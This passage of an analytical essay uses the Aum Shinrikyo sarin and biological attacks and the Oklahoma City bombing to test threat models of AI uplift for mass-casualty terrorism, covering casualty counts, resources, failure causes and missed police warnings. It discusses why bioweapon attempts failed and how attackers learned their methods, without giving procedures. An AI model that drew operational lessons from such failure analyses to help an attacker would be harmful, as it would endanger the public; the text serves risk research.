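# Aum Shinrikyo, Oklahoma City and other non-state mass-casualty plots as evidence about AI-enabled threats

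## Why are attacks from 1995 used to judge threats from AI?

On 20 March 1995, during the morning rush hour, five members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 13 people killed and more than 5,800 injured. Recent reports put the death toll at 14 because another victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing* (2025).

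Thirty days later, on 19 April 1995, the former US Army soldier Timothy McVeigh parked a truck carrying a homemade bomb in front of the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City. The explosion killed 168 people, including 19 children. Anti-government ideology had radicalised McVeigh and his accomplice, Terry Nichols, according to the Clinton Presidential Library's *Oklahoma City Bombing*.

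Writers who try to estimate what AI might do for terrorists often return to the attacks of 1995, and to Aum far more than to McVeigh, although neither attack involved AI. One reason is that there are few other cases to study. In an issue brief, Philipp Bleek of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies calls Aum's biological weapons programme the most extensive known at the time of writing by any private group. He counts only one other known attempt of the kind, the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001. Specialists in biological risks also presumably knew about Aum before they began to think about AI, since *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) traces national and international rules for managing those risks partly to attacks such as Aum's.

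### Terms

Aum and the Oklahoma City bombers were non-state actors, meaning they did not act for a government. They carried out mass-casualty attacks, which are meant to kill or injure large numbers of people. There is no agreed threshold for "large". In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, models only disease outbreaks that kill more than 10,000 people, about 60 times the death toll of Oklahoma City and 700 times that of Aum's Tokyo attack. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets a higher threshold for a catastrophe, at something like several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order. Using the 1995 attacks to judge the risk of events this large requires a lot of extrapolation.

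Sarin is a CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear) weapon. Chin mentions that some writers add explosives to the list, but writers more often treat bombs, like guns and vehicles, as means of conventional attack. Under that definition, Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin attack was a CBRN attack, while the Oklahoma City bombing that year was a conventional one.

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, compared with what they could do without the AI system. The American research institute RAND (2024) compared plans for biological attacks that people drew up with and without large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were. Those models are now long out of date. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology*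 (2026) that by mid-2025 the company's measurements pointed to substantial uplift in several relevant areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success".

The idea of uplift also helps explain why old cases seem relevant. Chin, writing in September 2025, saw no credible claim that AI had suggested a previously unknown way to make a biological weapon. Instead, it made steps in existing methods easier. If so, earlier attempts to use those methods can show where the difficulties lay. This assumption may be becoming less reliable. The security analyst Peter Bergen, in *CTC Sentinel* (2026), reports that in August 2026 scientists at Stanford University announced 16 new viruses that an AI program had designed. None of them causes disease in people, but to the extent that AI makes new methods possible, past failures with the old ones are less informative.

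### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, with what aim and resources, by what general route, and what could stop them. In its simplest numerical form it has three parts. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, write it as a product:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is the harm when one does. For most purposes this is too coarse, because quite different things can raise or lower an attempt rate. A finer version has five parts:

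expected harm per year = N × a × (1 − s) × w × H

Here N is the number of people or groups who want to carry out such an attack in a given year, and a is the share of them with the resources and skill to make a serious attempt. s is the chance that somebody stops them first, w is the chance that the attack works if nobody stops it, and H is the harm if it works. Righetti uses a similar chain with six links, but starts with how many people could do the technical work and then asks how many of them would want to.

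Suppose, for illustration, that 100 groups have the intent, 1 in 100 of them has the means, the authorities stop half of the attempts, 1 in 10 of the remaining attacks works, and a working attack kills 1,000 people. Multiplying these gives 50 expected deaths a year. If AI tripled the share of groups with the means, the figure would rise to 150. If the authorities then began to stop five attempts in six, it would fall back to 50. Even an accurate measurement of uplift therefore covers only one or two of the factors needed to estimate expected deaths.

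Of these parts, a past attack is most useful for estimating resources and skill, because after a major attack investigators examine who the attackers were, what they owned and how long they took. It is much less useful for estimating how many people intend to attack, since one case proves only that the number is not zero. To estimate a rate, an analyst also needs to count the years without an attack and the people who wanted to attack but never began, whom hardly anyone records.

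The chance of being stopped is harder to estimate. A lawyer for the Tokyo survivors told ABC News that the attack "could have been prevented", and he may well be right, but he was judging one police investigation in one country. Aum's repeated attempts give a handful of trials from which to guess the chance that an attack works, though all were by the same organisation. A real death toll shows that an attack can kill at least that many people. Amodei points out that none of the best-known attacks by skilled individuals or groups used a contagious agent, so their death tolls don't set an upper limit on how many people such an agent could kill.

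Which past cases are relevant also depends on the threat model. Righetti studies "lone wolves", whom he defines as up to five people acting without direction from a terrorist organisation or a state. He leaves Aum out because more than five of its members worked on weapons. McVeigh would fit the definition, since the FBI's *Oklahoma City Bombing* names only one man who helped him build the bomb and one more who knew of the plot. Because past cases cover so few parts of the threat model, Righetti combines them with rates for comparable events in other fields and with expert judgement.

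### Aum in writing about AI risk

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) opens its chapter on malicious use with a scene from the Tokyo attack, in which five men board separate trains, drop their bags and leave, and within minutes commuters are choking. It gives the toll as 13 dead and 5,800 "seriously injured", but "seriously" goes too far, because the official figure counts people who received relief payments. The paper says the cult's motive was to bring about the end of the world, then makes the general claim that powerful technologies can empower people with the worst intentions. At this point in the argument, Aum is used to establish motive, as an example for readers who doubt that anyone would want to kill strangers without limit.

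The chapter also claims that the chance of an engineered pandemic that kills millions is proportional to the number of people with the skills and access to make the pathogen. It puts that number at about 30,000. AI assistants could raise the number, and therefore the risk, by orders of magnitude. In terms of the five parts above, the risk grows in proportion only if the newcomers are as willing, as persistent and as hard to catch as existing experts. They might be more dangerous than the experts or much less so. Righetti avoids this assumption by making separate estimates for people with different levels of training.

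In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) begin their passage on bioterrorism with Aum, which "operating with limited expertise" made a chemical weapon, killed 13 people and injured over 5,000. They argue that similar groups could do far worse with AI, which could guide them through designing and releasing lethal pathogens. This argument moves quickly from chemical to biological weapons. Aum's chemical attack was at least a partial success by the attackers' own standards, but its efforts with biological weapons failed.

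Amodei keeps the two apart. He cites the sarin attack as the work of a skilled organisation, and takes up the biological efforts in an endnote. Seiichi Endo, who had trained in virology at Kyoto University, tried to produce biological agents for the cult, but "even he lacked enough expertise and resources to succeed". The bar is substantially lower now, Amodei adds, and language models could lower it further. (The note calls Endo the cult's leader. That was Shoko Asahara, who founded it.)

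Bergen draws a seemingly opposite lesson from the same facts. Aum recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars from its followers, yet it killed few people in a crowded, enclosed place. For Bergen, this shows how high the barriers were to killing many people with weapons of mass destruction. After the attacks of September 2001, American officials feared that al-Qaeda would soon use such weapons, and he thinks they would have worried less had they known this history better. But he also thinks AI and synthetic biology will probably lower those barriers.

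Accounts of Aum Shinrikyo variously describe it as a group with limited expertise, a skilled organisation and an employer of real scientists. These differences affect what the case implies about AI. If Aum's members were amateurs, an AI system could supply the expertise they lacked. If they were competent scientists with ample money, their failure suggests that something else was missing, and it is less obvious that an AI system would have provided it.

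### The inference and its premises

The argument behind these passages is that earlier biological attacks that failed for lack of information might succeed once AI tools can bridge that gap. RAND researchers made this argument in October 2023, in a sentence quoted by the news site Impakter. RAND's 2024 report says that Aum's biological attack failed because the cult did not understand the bacterium it was working with.

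1. Aum wanted to kill very large numbers of people, tried to do so with biological weapons, and failed.
2. It failed for want of knowledge.
3. AI systems can now supply that knowledge, in a form such a group could use.
4. Nothing else would have stopped a group that had the knowledge.
5. Similar groups exist, or will exist, and would choose this kind of attack.

Therefore a similar group would now succeed.

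Aum's attempt and failure are well documented. The claim about why it failed is less certain, partly because "knowledge" includes both facts that anyone can write down and tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice or from colleagues and find hard to pass on in writing. An AI system could be excellent at the facts but poor at the skill. Amodei replies that models may offer more than facts. He expects them to walk an ordinary person through a long process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps somebody with a broken computer.

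The conclusion depends on the claim that nothing else would have stopped the group, which writers seldom state. Showing that Aum lacked something it needed does not show that it had everything else. Kempkey and colleagues write that knowledge of how to build a weapon has "rarely been the only limiting factor". Groups also need materials, a cohesive organisation, and the ability to turn a plan into an attack. Many do not want to carry out this sort of attack, because indiscriminate killing would alienate the communities that provide their recruits and money.

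Oklahoma City also bears on the claim about willing groups. McVeigh and Nichols knew enough to kill 168 people with a conventional bomb. If two men could do that in 1995, ignorance is unlikely to be the main thing that keeps most violent people from killing on that scale, and better information alone might change less than one would expect. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is a related one, that most attackers are disturbed individuals who may not have the patience for a project that takes months, even with an AI system to guide them. He calls this "very flimsy protection", since the motive has to arise only once. Aum's conduct gives him some support, because Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. Bleek suggests treating failed attacks as possible harbingers of more successful ones.

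A weaker version of the argument, closer to RAND's "might succeed", is that lack of knowledge was one of the things that held Aum back, and that AI reduces it, so a similar group would have a better chance today. This seems hard to deny, since it requires only that one or two factors in the product rise, not that every other obstacle give way. But it doesn't show how much they will rise, and a government or an AI company needs some idea of that to decide how much to spend on safeguards. Kempkey and colleagues rate it as likely that AI-assisted planning will increase both the attempt rate and the success rate of catastrophic attacks, but they warn that the rating concerns only the direction of the change.

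## What did Aum Shinrikyo have, and what did it achieve?

What AI could have added to Aum Shinrikyo depends on what the cult already had. It had thousands of members, trained scientists, perhaps $1 billion in assets and about five years. By the latest counts, it killed 22 people in two sarin attacks. Its biological attacks caused no known human casualties.

### Where the evidence comes from

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) is an early and still much-used account in English. The subcommittee's staff finished it in October 1995, seven months after the Tokyo attack, using information from government agencies in the United States and abroad, current and former cult members, outside experts and subpoenaed documents. They acknowledged that most of the Japanese trials were still running, that to their knowledge no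 American official had questioned the defendants, and that they had concealed some of their own sources. Some of their information on the cult's money comes from Japanese press reports that cited the police. The numbers are best treated as early estimates.

Prosecutors presented the evidence about the killings at the Japanese trials, and some official casualty counts are still based on trial records. But prosecutors had little reason to reconstruct attacks that had hurt nobody. Bleek writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that the Japanese authorities were more interested in the chemical weapons than the biological ones because the chemical weapons had caused casualties. The courts also never heard from Hideo Murai, who ran the cult's science ministry, because an assailant killed him on 23 April 1995, a month after the Tokyo attack.

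Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, tried to fill the gap. He told VICE that after the attacks of September 2001, people argued hypothetically about whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction, although one group had already tried. He asked Japanese officials to pass on a request for interviews to imprisoned members of the cult, and some agreed. The interviews began in 2008, and Danzig's team also corresponded with former leaders. The team included Marc Sageman, who advised the US Army on insider threats, the scientists Terrance Leighton and Lloyd Hough, and two Japanese colleagues. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, published the results as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011). The second edition (Danzig and colleagues, 2012) added analysis of the weapons programmes and the difficulties the cult ran into.

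According to Bleek, nobody seems to have questioned the key members in any detail about the biological programme before then. In 1995 the Senate staff could write only that Aum "may have" attempted at least one biological attack on the people of Tokyo. Danzig's team later learned of attacks on six places in 1990 alone, and several more in 1993.

The interviews also have limits. The prisoners were recalling events from 13 to 18 years earlier, some were under sentence of death, and nobody knows what those who refused would have said. Several technical points rest on the memory of only one or two people. Much of this section comes from Bleek's brief, which isn't an independent check on Danzig because Bleek, as he discloses, worked on the early stages of the project. More testimony is unlikely, since Japan executed Asahara and 12 of his followers, including the heads of the biological and chemical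 work, in July 2018.

### From yoga school to murder

Shoko Asahara was born Chizuo Matsumoto in 1955, the son of a poor tatami maker. He was legally blind and went to schools for the blind, then worked in acupuncture and ran a pharmacy. According to the Senate staff, police arrested him in 1982 on suspicion of selling unregulated medicines, and the pharmacy went bankrupt. In 1984 he set up a company that ran a yoga school and published books. He had 15 followers at the time, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*. In 1987 he renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo.

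By 1985, Asahara was predicting an apocalypse. According to Bleek, he first claimed that he and his followers could help avert it, later taught that it was inevitable and that only they would survive, and finally taught that they should bring it about sooner by attacking other people.

The first death came in late 1988, when a follower accidentally drowned during ritual exercises and Asahara had the body burned in secret. According to Fair Observer, publicity would have strengthened the campaigns against Aum and endangered its standing as a religious organisation. Shuji Taguchi, a disciple who had taken part in the cover-up, then said he would go to the police, and other members killed him on Asahara's orders. His murder, in February 1989, is the first crime on the Japanese Ministry of Justice's list of Aum's crimes.

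In August 1989 the Tokyo government recognised Aum as a religious corporation, which gave it large tax breaks and considerable protection from official scrutiny. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented groups of worried parents, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Before the murders, Asahara had asked his disciples which poison was the most potent, and one of them answered botulinum. They did not use it on Sakamoto, but they remained interested in it.

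Three months later Asahara and 24 members of his inner circle ran for parliament. Former members told the Senate staff that he was very confident of winning. He received about 1,700 of some 500,000 votes, and the other 24 lost too. The staff reported near-universal agreement that this humiliation was the final turning point, after which talk of Armageddon became incessant. That account is plausible but a little too simple, because by February 1990 Aum had already killed four people and Asahara had already asked about poisons. The defeat seems to have changed Aum's choice of targets more than its willingness to kill.

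### The biological attacks of 1990 and 1993

After the election Asahara ordered his followers to obtain botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria make. According to Bleek, they were already releasing their product from trucks in early 1990, a few months at most after the order. Their targets were two US naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody fell ill, not even members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the authorities noticed nothing.

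The leaders had good reason to expect this, because their own animal tests had shown no effect, but they went ahead anyway. A member once fell into the material and nearly drowned, but he showed no signs of poisoning. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* gives a common explanation, that the cult made large amounts of toxin but crude methods left it harmless. Bleek thinks it more likely that Aum never had the right bacteria and so made little or no toxin.

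The programme stopped in late 1990 for reasons unrelated to its results, and resumed in 1992 with anthrax. Bleek found no outside event that explains the return and attributes it to Asahara's whims. In 1993 members released their material over a residential neighbourhood from the roof of an Aum building, and later from a truck in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell. Some birds and pets apparently died, though it is unclear whether the release killed them, and no people are known to have been harmed. The cult then returned to botulinum toxin and used small amounts against individuals and a subway station, again without effect.

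Aum's anthrax most likely failed because the strain was harmless. Analysts long attributed this to a blunder, perhaps a clerical error. But two key members told Danzig's team that the people on the project knew the strain was harmless and carried on anyway. If they were right, the mistake was more one of judgement than of ignorance. Nobody has confirmed their account, and the two members, who had years in prison to think about the failure, may have preferred not to remember it as a blunder.

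Bleek calls the cult's failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes would each have been enough to produce it. They included a harmless organism, contamination, crude production and poor methods of release. He also thinks that members with a dangerous organism would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. This counts against the premise that only a lack of knowledge stopped the cult. It seems to have lacked several things, and it did not get far enough to discover most of them.

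### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum worked on chemical weapons alongside biological ones, and eventually instead of them. Masami Tsuchiya, who held a master's degree in organic chemistry, reportedly confessed to leading the team that made the sarin. According to the Senate staff, he was said to have joined because the cult's research facilities were better than his university's. Tsuchiya's training suited his task, whereas Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had studied viruses, and anthrax and botulinum toxin both come from bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) records that Danzig emphasized this difference in hands-on skill when he presented his study. He and his colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones.

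The cult may have tested sarin on a remote sheep station it owned in Australia. Members flew there in 1993, and the Australian police later found 29 dead sheep on the property, with traces consistent with sarin. Danzig told VICE that he could believe in such a test, but put it "in the unknown category" because he never got access to the police report. He dismissed the story that Aum had gone there to test a nuclear bomb.

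On 27 June 1994, Aum members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They meant to kill judges who were hearing a civil case against the cult. The judges survived, but seven of their neighbours died, and an eighth victim died in 2008. Nine months later, five members released sarin in five train cars on three Tokyo subway lines that pass through Kasumigaseki, the station that serves the main government ministries.

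Besides sarin, Aum produced small amounts of several other chemical agents and tried to assassinate individuals with some of them. Japanese courts convicted members of killing one man with the nerve agent VX in December 1994, so Bleek is not quite right that these attempts consistently failed. Still, the two sarin attacks caused nearly all the harm from the chemical programme.

The police raided the cult's properties on 22 March 1995, two days after the subway attack. They arrested Asahara on 16 May, and had arrested about 400 members by the autumn. Aum was still gaining followers when the Senate staff visited Japan five months after the attack, even though most of its leaders were in custody. In 2020 the PSIA estimated that Aleph, the largest successor group, was recruiting more than 100 people a year.

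### How many people did Aum kill and injure?

Published figures for the Tokyo attack range from 12 to 14 dead and from about 5,000 to more than 6,000 injured. They differ almost entirely because they were compiled on different dates and counted in different ways, rather than because sources disagree about what happened.

The figure of 12 dead comes from the charges against Asahara and his followers and from their trials. Japan's National Police Agency raised it to 13 after a nationwide survey of victims (UPI, 2010). The death in 2020 brought it to 14, the number given in Jiji Press' *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary*. Older works that give 12 or 13 were correct when written.

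For the injured there are three methods:

- The estimate of "more than 5,000" comes from the Tokyo Fire Department's records of the people it took to hospital. It leaves out anyone who got there on their own or felt ill only later.
- The official figure of 5,800, based on relief payments, presumably leaves out victims who never applied.
- The police survey found 6,252 people with injuries "of varying degrees" by the end of February 2010. It is the most complete count, and probably the source of the "more than 6,000" in recent reports.

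None of these figures measures how many people sarin seriously poisoned, because people who were frightened or had mild symptoms also went to hospital. On the latest counts, about 450 people were injured for every death in Tokyo, so the attack ranks very differently by casualties than by deaths.

The counts for Matsumoto differ even more. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives seven dead and over 500 injured, whereas the PSIA gives eight dead and 140 injured. The eighth death is the one in 2008. The PSIA takes its figures from criminal trial records, so its injury count probably covers only the cases that prosecutors set out to prove, while the higher count probably includes everybody who reported symptoms.

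The latest figures for the two cities add up to 22 dead. Danzig's team gave 20 in 2011, before the most recent death in Tokyo. ABC News reports that Aum killed 27 people in all its attacks, which looks too low. Given the newer counts, it would leave only five victims outside the two sarin attacks. Taguchi, the three Sakamotos and Kiyoshi Kariya, whom members abducted in February 1995 to get money from his sister, already make five, and Aum also killed dissidents in 1994. The total of 27 probably dates from the trials and leaves out survivors who died later.

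### An inventory

Estimates of Aum's size vary more than the casualty counts, partly because many of the estimates came from the cult. The U.S. State Department's *Aum Supreme Truth (Aum)* (2000) repeats the cult's claim of 9,000 members in Japan and up to 40,000 worldwide at the time of the attack. The table compares this claim with other estimates.

| Resource | Estimates | Source |
|---|---|---|
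| Members in Japan, 1995 | 9,000 to about 10,000 | U.S. State Department; Bleek |
| Members worldwide, 1995 | 40,000 to 60,000; the cult claimed up to 65,000 | U.S. State Department; Senate staff |
| Members who personally carried out attacks and other serious crimes | About 12 | Bleek |
| Staff of the science ministry | More than 300, only some of them skilled scientists | Senate staff |
| Assets | Over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion | Japanese government estimate, in the Senate staff study |
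| Spending on chemical, biological and similar weapons | "Millions of dollars"; no reliable total | Bleek |
| Properties in Japan | 16 to about 24 | Senate staff; Bleek |
| Time from the first attack with such weapons to the last | About five years, with a break from late 1990 to 1992 | Bleek |

The worldwide totals are much larger than the Japanese ones because of Russia. The Senate staff thought Aum had about three times as many members there as in Japan, which, with 10,000 Japanese members, gives about 40,000 for the two countries. But Japanese citizens held all the senior posts, and the staff believed that tens of thousands of followers were innocent devotees. The 40,000 figure is therefore mostly irrelevant to judging what a group needs to build such weapons.

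The same caution applies to the $1 billion. Aum's wealth grew from less than 430 million yen (about $4.3 million) in August 1989 to more than 100 billion yen by the time of the subway attack. Followers who wanted to reach a higher state of consciousness had to hand over everything they owned, sometimes including a house in Tokyo. The cult charged $10,000 a month to rent headgear that supposedly tuned the wearer's brain waves to Asahara's, and sold his bath water. One community reportedly paid it $9.2 million to leave town. The cult also ran noodle restaurants, a telephone dating club and a chain of computer shops, and the Japanese authorities concluded that it made and sold illegal drugs.

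Much of this money was tied up in land or passed through the businesses. Aum reportedly paid foreign companies more than $400 million in three years, of which about $300 million went to a Taiwanese supplier for computers and parts. Nobody has published a reliable total for the weapons programmes, but even if "millions" meant tens of millions, they would have cost a few per cent of Aum's assets. Writers who compare the $1 billion with the 22 deaths overstate how much Aum spent to cause them, though they are right that it did not lack money.

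The science ministry's staff of 300 is only a rough upper limit on the number of skilled people Aum had, since few people did the work that mattered. Murai had studied physics and worked in research at the steelmaker Kobe Steel. Tsuchiya was a chemist and Endo a virologist. Tomomasa Nakagawa, who worked on the biological weapons, was a medical doctor, as was Ikuo Hayashi, one of the men who released the sarin in Tokyo. These were young professionals, mostly in their twenties or thirties, and several had good degrees from leading universities. But none of those the Senate staff describe is known to have worked in a weapons programme before, so the work was mostly new to them.

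Aum also recruited soldiers. Former Aum members told the Senate staff that about 100 current and former members of Japan's Self-Defense Forces had joined, though the forces admitted to only 20. Some of these recruits gave other Aum members military training or took part in burglaries.

### How the organisation shaped the result

Aum copied the structure of a state, with two dozen ministries and agencies under Asahara. But the inner circle personally carried out assassinations, released biological and chemical agents, and even drove the trucks. According to Bleek, ordinary followers helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making.

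This kept knowledge of the plots within a small group whose members had all committed serious crimes. Bleek thinks each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, because anyone who left was already guilty. Nakagawa's story shows how the group dealt with doubts. He had taken part in the murder of the Sakamoto family and told Danzig that he was anguished about it afterwards. He went to Asahara, who had him locked in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara's preaching. Nakagawa said he never looked back after that. When Danzig asked whether he had felt remorse about the subway attack, he said that unfortunately he had not.

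Danzig called the arrangement a double-edged sword. The leaders who ran the weapons projects also reported on them to Asahara, and according to CNAS they often embellished the progress of their pet projects to win his favour. Because so few people knew about the projects, hardly anybody could correct them. This may help explain why Aum attacked six places with a product that its own tests had shown to be harmless, although the interviews do not establish what Asahara knew about those tests.

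Asahara and his circle also kept changing their minds about which weapon they wanted. They were drawn to ideas from science fiction, such as giant mirrors in space and guns that would turn people into atoms. Several members went to Serbia to search the archive of the inventor Nikola Tesla for a machine that causes earthquakes. Aum bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium. It bought a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union and planned to make as many as 1,000 assault rifles. According to the police, more than 100 members worked on the rifles, but the project produced little. Bleek blames short attention spans and a habit of neglecting technical problems.

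Yet the cult did not give up on killing large numbers of people. It failed with a toxin in 1990 and with anthrax in 1993, then returned to the toxin later that year. "It's striking that they kept coming back to this," Danzig said of the biological work. By the time Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, he had sarin as an alternative.

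The five years in the inventory overstate the effort Aum put into any one weapon. Its biological work stopped for well over a year, and Aum divided the rest of its time among two biological agents, several chemical ones, rifles, lasers and the search for uranium. A group with the same people and money might have got further by sticking to one project. Bleek attributes Aum's failures as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and thinks some future group may be less inept. Whether that is a concern depends on how many such groups there are.

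### Missed warnings and the fear of raids

Danzig and colleagues called the police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax". This was partly because a 1947 law barred the authorities from investigating a recognised religion's "religious activities or doctrine". Japan had passed the law under American influence after the wartime state had persecuted religious groups. The police could still investigate crimes, but Japanese officials and experts on cults told the Senate staff that the law and the government's reluctance made this difficult or impossible in practice.

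The first major missed opportunity to stop Aum came after the murder of the Sakamotos. In 1990 Kazuaki Okazaki, one of the killers, sent the police a map of where the bodies were and hinted that he would confess to everything in return for a lighter sentence, but Japan had no plea bargaining. A former prosecutor who led investigations of Aum argues in Facts and Details' *Trials of Aum Shinrokyo Cult Members and Fate of the Cult* that if plea bargaining had existed, the police might have arrested Asahara much earlier and prevented the later crimes. He may be right, although he is judging with knowledge that the police didn't have at the time. The Senate staff's sources also concluded that the lack of any response emboldened the cult to attack more of its enemies.

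In 1993, when people near the Aum building in Tokyo complained about the smell, police officers came and took samples. Nobody tested them until after the subway attack. An earlier test might well have revealed what Aum was trying to make, almost two years before the attack, even though the strain was harmless.

After the Matsumoto attack, there was much more evidence to follow up. Japanese newspapers reported that sarin had been found at or near Aum's commune in the village of Kamikuishiki, and linked the cult to the attack. Aum denied it. American agencies paid the cult little attention. "They weren't on our radar screen," a senior law enforcement official told the Senate staff.

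Even so, the police disrupted the weapons programmes several times, mostly without meaning to. In the autumn of 1990 they arrested three Aum leaders for fraud in a land purchase, without knowing that the cult was building chemical weapons facilities on that land. A key member told Danzig's team that the leaders took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled both their chemical and their biological facilities. The biological work did not start again until 1992. When he presented the study, Danzig said that "paranoia is an important disruptive factor to be considered in these programs."

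This makes it harder to estimate how likely such a group is to be stopped, because the public was protected in good part by the leaders' overestimate of what the police knew. A calmer group in the same position would have kept working, and a group with better information about the police might have too.

By 1995 Aum had better information. Cult members in the Self-Defense Forces warned it that the police were planning a large raid on its facilities. According to the Senate staff, the raid was due on 20 March, and the warning prompted Aum to attack the subway that morning. In 1990, fear of a raid had led the cult to dismantle its weapons programme. It probably responded differently in 1995 because it had a weapon that worked.

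## What did the Oklahoma City bombers have, and what did they achieve?

Timothy McVeigh and Terry Nichols had little money, and no court has found that an organisation backed them. They prepared for about seven months and built a large truck bomb from commercially available materials. The bomb killed 168 people, more than seven times as many as Aum's two sarin attacks together.

Their plot left a fuller public record than Aum's weapons programmes, because American prosecutors had to reconstruct it in open court. The most useful document is *United States v. McVeigh* (1998), in which the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld McVeigh's conviction. It summarises what the government proved in 23 days of testimony. McVeigh later gave his biographers his own version, but he wanted credit as the mastermind, according to Famous Trials, a website by the law professor Douglas Linder. His account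 is therefore weak evidence of what other people did.

### From the army to Waco

McVeigh joined the US Army in May 1988 and in basic training met Nichols, who shared his deep suspicion of the federal government. At Fort Riley in Kansas, he also met Michael Fortier, who later became the main witness to the plot. McVeigh rose to sergeant, drove an armoured vehicle in the Gulf War, and won a Bronze Star. He then tried out for the Special Forces but gave up on the first day, and he left the army in December 1991. *How the Oklahoma City bombing forced Americans to confront a hidden threat* (Djangi, 2025) suggests that failing to join the Special Forces may have made him resent the government. He went home to upstate New York, worked as a security guard for little more than the minimum wage, and had bouts of serious depression.

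By his own account, McVeigh first thought of violence in August 1992, after federal agents fought a gun battle with a survivalist in Idaho. The siege at Waco, Texas, affected him more. In February 1993 federal agents tried to search the compound of the Branch Davidians, a religious sect, for illegal weapons, and ten people died in the shooting. A 51-day standoff followed, ending on 19 April 1993 in a fire that killed more than 70 people. McVeigh had travelled to Waco in March to sell anti-government bumper stickers, and he watched the fire on television at Nichols's farm in Michigan.

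McVeigh attacked on the second anniversary of the fire that ended the Waco siege. According to the Tenth Circuit, he told Michael Fortier and his wife, Lori, that he had chosen the Murrah Building partly because he believed the orders for Waco had come from there. He considered everyone who worked in it guilty by association. He hoped the bombing would start a general uprising, but none followed, so by that standard he failed.

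### Seven months of preparation

A federal grand jury dated the start of the conspiracy to 13 September 1994. Around that time McVeigh wrote to the Fortiers that he and Nichols had decided to take some kind of offensive action against the government. That autumn the two men bought some of their supplies and stole others. In November they robbed a gun dealer in Arkansas to pay for the plot. In December, McVeigh and Fortier drove to Oklahoma City to look at the building, and in January, McVeigh and Nichols sold the stolen guns, according to the timeline in CBS News' *The Crime*, which draws on court documents.

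McVeigh had trouble keeping his helpers. He asked Fortier to take part in the bombing, but Fortier refused and asked what would happen to all the people. McVeigh told him to think of them as storm troopers in *Star Wars*, who may be innocent as individuals but work for an evil empire. In March 1995 Nichols said he wanted to back out, according to Famous Trials. The government argued that he nonetheless helped McVeigh build the bomb the day before the attack.

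The plot lasted seven months, but the work took less time. The two men had gathered their supplies by the end of autumn, and McVeigh then waited for a date that meant something to him.

### What they had

| Resource | What the record shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People convicted of the conspiracy | Two | CBS News |
| Others who knew of the plan | Michael and Lori Fortier; McVeigh's sister had a vague warning | Tenth Circuit |
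| Money | Proceeds of a robbery; no reliable total for the cost | Tenth Circuit |
| Time | About seven months, September 1994 to April 1995 | Famous Trials |
| Training | Ordinary army service; McVeigh had experimented with explosives | Famous Trials; Tenth Circuit |
| Sources of knowledge | Several books that McVeigh had bought | Tenth Circuit |

Writers often put the cost of the attack at about $5,000, but this figure is uncertain, and neither the appeal court's summary of the evidence nor the CBS timeline gives a total. Several thousand dollars is plausible, since Famous Trials puts a single purchase at nearly $3,000. But the men stole part of what they used, so their spending understates the resources they needed, and a full account would also include their travel and their living costs during months without steady work. McVeigh may also have had income from bank robberies, since FBI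 reports cited on the same site make it probable that he took part in some with a gang of anti-government extremists. The exact sum hardly matters for a threat model, because many pairs of adults could raise even $50,000.

The prosecution showed that the attack closely followed several books that McVeigh owned and urged his friends to read. Djangi thinks McVeigh probably took inspiration from *The Turner Diaries*, a racist novel in which the heroes bomb a federal building. McVeigh's army job had little to do with bomb-making, but he was familiar with explosives and had tried them out beforehand. On this account, the bombers needed only published books and a little practice to learn what to do.

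Two men who were on death row with McVeigh gave a different account in a 2004 book, claiming he had told them that a hired expert advised him. If that were true, the bombers needed skilled help that the books couldn't provide, and an AI system might one day provide such help to someone else. But the claim rests on two convicted murderers repeating what they say McVeigh, also a convicted murderer, told them. The evidence that the bombers learned from books is much stronger, because it came out at trial, where McVeigh's lawyers could challenge it. It suggests that AI advice would have made little difference to this plot, because the bombers already had the information they needed.

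### The attack and the collapse of the building

The bomb exploded at 9:02 on a Wednesday morning, when 361 people were in the building. By CBS News' count, 163 of them died and 166 were injured. The dead included 118 people who worked there and 15 of the 21 children in the day-care centre. Four children who were visiting the building also died. Five people died outside it, one of them a volunteer who had come to rescue survivors.

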